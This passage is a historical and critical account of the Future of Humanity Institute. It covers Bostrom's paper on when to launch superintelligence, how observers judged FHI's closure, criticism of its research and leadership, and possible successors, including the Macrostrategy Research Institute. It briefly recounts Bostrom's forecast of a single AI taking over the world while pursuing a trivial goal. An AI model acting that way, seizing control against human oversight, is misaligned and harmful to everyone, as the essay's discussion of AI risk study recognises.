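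The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. This seems right, and it greatly affects the results. In the model, the main downside of waiting is that existing people die, at a rate of 2.5% a year. For someone who counts future generations equally, those deaths are still bad, but most of what is at stake remains. The main downside of waiting is then the much smaller chance that something else destroys civilisation first. "Astronomical Waste" uses this reasoning, which can justify very long delays.

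On fairness, Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But he does not address who would share in the benefits. In a footnote he suggests that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would count as beneficial in the first model, since the remaining 4% would live long enough to raise the average from 40 years to 56. When a reader raised this kind of case, Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable, although his table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

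The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his major influences, read the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But Häggström's reading has some basis, since the slogan begins with "swift" and the best choice in many of the model's scenarios is to reach AGI sooner than it would otherwise arrive.

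Bostrom's wording also varies. On his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong version he writes only that it "becomes plausible". The weaker wording fits his results better, since they include cases in which the best choice is to wait for decades or never launch at all.

Kulveit predicted that people would use the paper to suggest that faster AI development is desirable, and would retreat to its narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said the same was true of much of his other writing, because he had "no comparative advantage" in staying on message.

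## How observers judged the closure and what followed

Few people have commented publicly on MRI, but many commented on the end of FHI. Admirers thought Oxford had destroyed a rare place for studying unusual questions. Critics welcomed the closure, or thought FHI's research and leadership had been poor. Some who had run the institute believed it had largely done its job, because others had taken up its subjects.

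Press coverage reflected each outlet's interests. 404 Media's headline, *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, credited FHI with pioneering an important field. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* said that his institute "couldn't survive academia". BioEdge's *Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors* called it a powerhouse of controversial bioethical ideas. The Guardian's headline described Bostrom as "Elon Musk-backed". Ough complains that Musk had made only one donation and that the newspaper used the closure to retell effective altruism's scandals.

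### What admirers thought was lost

Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI research scholar, made the most detailed case for the institute's importance in a forum thread on Sandberg's report. He listed 14 ideas for which he thought FHI could claim significant credit. One was the information hazard, which is true information that could do harm if it spread. Another was the "unilateralist's curse", which affects groups in which any member can act alone. For example, if ten laboratories independently decide whether to publish a dangerous method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

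Another commenter replied that an ordinary philosophy faculty would consider the list of papers very short for nearly two decades of work. Ough thinks that without FHI, people would still have invented AI governance and considered whether AI could have feelings, but more slowly and with fewer trained people. He also suggests that some of FHI's influence may have backfired. Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, praised *Superintelligence*, and chief executives like him might have been less alert to the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Bostrom said it was too early to tell whether FHI had been a success.

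Former staff missed the place as well as the ideas. Lewis Hammond, who had learned of the closure from an IT worker, told Ough that his main feeling about FHI was gratitude. In his personal essay *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg writes that he often learned from the main whiteboard at Littlegate House what his colleagues were thinking about. If he tried a quick calculation there, others would stop to criticise it, and some of these conversations became long collaborations.

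The admirers are mostly describing the institute as it was before the freeze. By 2024, most of what they describe had already gone. The offices at Trajan House had no such room, the seminars had tailed off, and one forum commenter thought FHI had been dead for a while before it officially closed.

Carrick Flynn, the administrator who had dealt with the 308 emails, wrote in the forum thread that operations staff had made sacrifices with "terrible consequences" for their health, their families and sometimes their careers. He confirmed that Tanya Singh had worked 21- and 22-hour days. Flynn was grateful to the staff but did not want anyone to copy them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former administrator who had criticised FHI's dealings with the university, agreed. He wrote that FHI praised people for working absurdly long hours when it should have fixed the problems that made those hours necessary,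 and that this had contributed to his decision to leave.

### The case against FHI

The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, had criticised Bostrom since at least 2006 for supporting genetic enhancement. Its *End of the Future of Humanity* calls the closure good news for the future of humanity and describes effective altruism, longtermism, genetic enhancement and transhumanism as "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". This description resembles Émile Torres's charge that eugenic thinking lies behind longtermism.

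The movements do share a history. Sandberg himself writes that the transhumanism of the 1990s gave rise to rationalism, a movement devoted to better reasoning, which gave rise to effective altruism. The Future of Humanity Institute's first major project was about human enhancement, and its closing statement lists among its key papers a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom on selecting embryos for cognitive ability.

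But this history does not show that longtermism depends on eugenics. The argument of "Astronomical Waste" depends on how many people could live in the future, and it would be just as strong if nobody ever altered or selected a gene. Longtermism also draws a good deal on the moral philosophers Derek Parfit and John Broome. FHI wound down most of its enhancement work after about 2010 because it expected AI and global catastrophes to matter more. Torres's charge has more force against Bostrom's own support for genetic screening, though how much depends largely on whether "eugenics" includes choices that parents make freely.

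Carla Cremer, the former research scholar who had called Bostrom's leadership autocratic, also told Ough that a good part of the research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. She considers it a mistake to sort existential risks into separate categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change, and thinks researchers should instead study the institutions and incentives that raise the overall level of risk.

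Ough illustrates this with factory farming. Farmers profit from crowding animals together, while everyone shares the risk of a new disease. People who treat pandemics as a separate problem may recommend better protective equipment, but someone following Cremer's approach would also ask why farming makes outbreaks more likely.

FHI's people usually reply that such upstream work is worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institute. This defends their choice of projects but does not answer the complaint about quality. A better reply is that some of FHI's work did deal with interactions between people and institutions, such as the unilateralist's curse and a 2013 paper that modelled rival teams racing to build AI. But these were abstract models, and Cremer could fairly say that they reveal little about how real institutions behave.

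Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, defended FHI's scholarship. He told Ough that Bostrom and his colleagues had backed up their fame with "significant research", and compared them favourably with Stephen Hawking, Jared Diamond and Steven Pinker, who had written about humanity's fate without becoming experts on it. But Baum thought one of FHI's best-known forecasts was out of date. Bostrom had imagined a single powerful AI taking over the world while pursuing a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, whereas Baum expected many AI systems to coexist. He thought it a little harsh to call the earlier forecast a mistake, and said it might yet prove right. Baum was defending FHI's seriousness, so he and Cremer disagree less than they seem to.

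Sandberg writes in his essay that if FHI had an intellectual failing, it was probably that its members came to share a worldview that needed to be challenged more often. He therefore hopes for several institutes like FHI, but with different outlooks from one another.

Sympathetic people also criticised Bostrom's leadership. During the university's investigation in 2023, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued in *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* that the apology had shown poor judgement and had complicated FHI's relations with the university, staff, funders and collaborators. After the closure, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that Bostrom's poor handling of the Faculty was probably the biggest single cause. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose resignation letter had made a similar criticism, nevertheless told Ough that Bostrom "did a great job building FHI". Bostrom was quite possibly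 the right person to start FHI but not to run it once it had grown.

### Whether FHI had finished its work

FHI's closing statement is more optimistic. It says that subjects that once barely survived at the edge of one philosophy department are now studied at leading AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised research centres. Bostrom had written much the same on his website before the closure, and Flynn, who blamed Oxford for FHI's closure, still thought its mission was "safe now".

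Ough reports that dozens of former FHI staff work at AI companies, in think tanks and in government. Jan Leike, who spent time at FHI and then helped create a standard method of training language models on human feedback, had moved to Anthropic by 2024. Stuart Armstrong had co-founded a company trying to build safe AI. According to *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, the welfare of AI systems, which Bostrom and Shulman helped make a subject of research, is now on Anthropic's agenda, and Toby Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and contributed to a major UN report.

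Some of FHI's people have also moved to other institutions. The Governance of AI Program, which left Oxford in 2021, became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ough wrote in 2025 that it was helping to shape how society manages AI. By then Ord and Moorhouse were at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligence and is based in Oxford but has no tie to the university. William MacAskill also works there. Forethought's page *Fin Moorhouse* lists articles by him up to January 2026, on subjects including space debris and what a very good future would require. 80,000 Hours calls Forethought the clearest current example of an organisation focused on AI macrostrategy.

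Other possible successors to FHI are less certain. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, part of an independent institute in Stockholm, and hoped in 2024 that it could become something like FHI for northern Europe. Ough thought in 2025 that it would give Sandberg a similarly wide range of subjects. Both were describing the new centre's prospects, as it was too early to say what it had achieved. When FHI closed, Häggström took comfort in several institutes that it had helped inspire, but one of them, the Global Priorities Institute, closed 15 months later.

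In the LessWrong post *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”*, the organiser of a planned direct replacement for FHI asked for researchers, funders and people who might start new projects. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that handled MRI's 2024 funding, would have housed the new institute. One commenter welcomed the idea but warned against copying FHI closely, because the world had changed and the institute would lack Bostrom's research taste. Ough still described it as a proposal in 2025, and it is not among the organisations that 80,000 Hours lists.

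FHI's established subjects have mostly survived, but the kind of research that produced them is still rare. 80,000 Hours estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research related to AI, in a few very small teams. Researchers may still need to look for new subjects, even though the older ones have succeeded.

However, researchers at a group called ACS Research have written about "gradual disempowerment", the possibility that people lose control of their societies little by little as AI takes over more of what they do. Forethought has argued that society should prepare for a range of neglected problems that rapid AI progress could bring. Much of this newer work starts from AI, while FHI also had people thinking about alien life, human enhancement and the physical limits of civilisation, and the field may have lost some of that breadth.

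Sandberg seems torn about whether FHI should have continued. He writes that it closed before its time and could have achieved far more, but he is glad that it never came to exist only to keep itself going. FHI lasted 19 years, and a friend suggested to him that every organisation should close after 20 and start again only if people still need it.

### Whether MRI is a successor

There has been very little public commentary on MRI. In April 2024, forum users noticed Bostrom's new title, found the company's registration and remarked that it did not seem to have a website. 80,000 Hours leaves MRI out of its list of macrostrategy organisations and recommends Bostrom separately, as an independent researcher. The list is for job seekers, so MRI may be missing only because it is not hiring. Torres, Cremer and Baum were all discussing FHI, and their opinions cannot be applied to MRI, which is much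 smaller and has a different structure.

MRI has some connection with FHI apart from Bostrom. According to one of the forum users, its director, Toby Newberry, had spent a few years at FHI and the Global Priorities Institute. The latter lists two of his reports from 2021, including one on how many lives the future might hold. FHI also had its own macrostrategy team. Its *Macrostrategy Research Group* page lists the team's subjects as existential risk, future technology, population ethics and anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist to observe the world. Bostrom's recent work would fit there easily. But FHI also had groups working on biosecurity, AI safety and AI governance, and nothing public suggests that MRI has such groups.

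In his final report, Sandberg says that repeating FHI would mainly require exceptional people, tolerance for eccentrics, protection from administration, short renewable contracts and very few organisational meetings. He adds that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum.

MRI meets some of these conditions almost automatically, because it has no faculty above it and is small enough to need few meetings. Its known grants are for general support, so Bostrom can probably follow his interests, although the money has come in separate annual rounds.

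MRI's employment terms are not public, and it is doubtful whether short contracts are a good idea. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the forum thread that they put off established academics, especially those with families, who would have to give up a permanent job. FHI relied on short contracts because it was so difficult to dismiss staff at Oxford, and an independent company has less need of them.

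Sandberg quotes an FHI member who thought that exceptional people and the culture they create mattered most, and who compared copying only the organisational structure to a "cargo cult". A gathering of such people is the condition MRI does not visibly meet, since Bostrom is still the only researcher publicly associated with it.

This may matter less to Bostrom than it would to most people. At FHI he often worked through the night, and Singh knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. 80,000 Hours warns that independent researchers tend to get less feedback and have fewer ways to influence others, but Bostrom is famous and can still send drafts to Sandberg, Ord and Cotton-Barratt.

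A young researcher without his reputation doesn't have these advantages. FHI gave such researchers a salary, two years to explore, and colleagues who would stop at a whiteboard and point out their mistakes. It also gave them Oxford's name. Cotton-Barratt thought FHI had relied on Oxford's reputation early on and later added more to it than it had gained. MRI seems to give Bostrom the freedom he wanted, but there is no sign that it offers other researchers a place like FHI.
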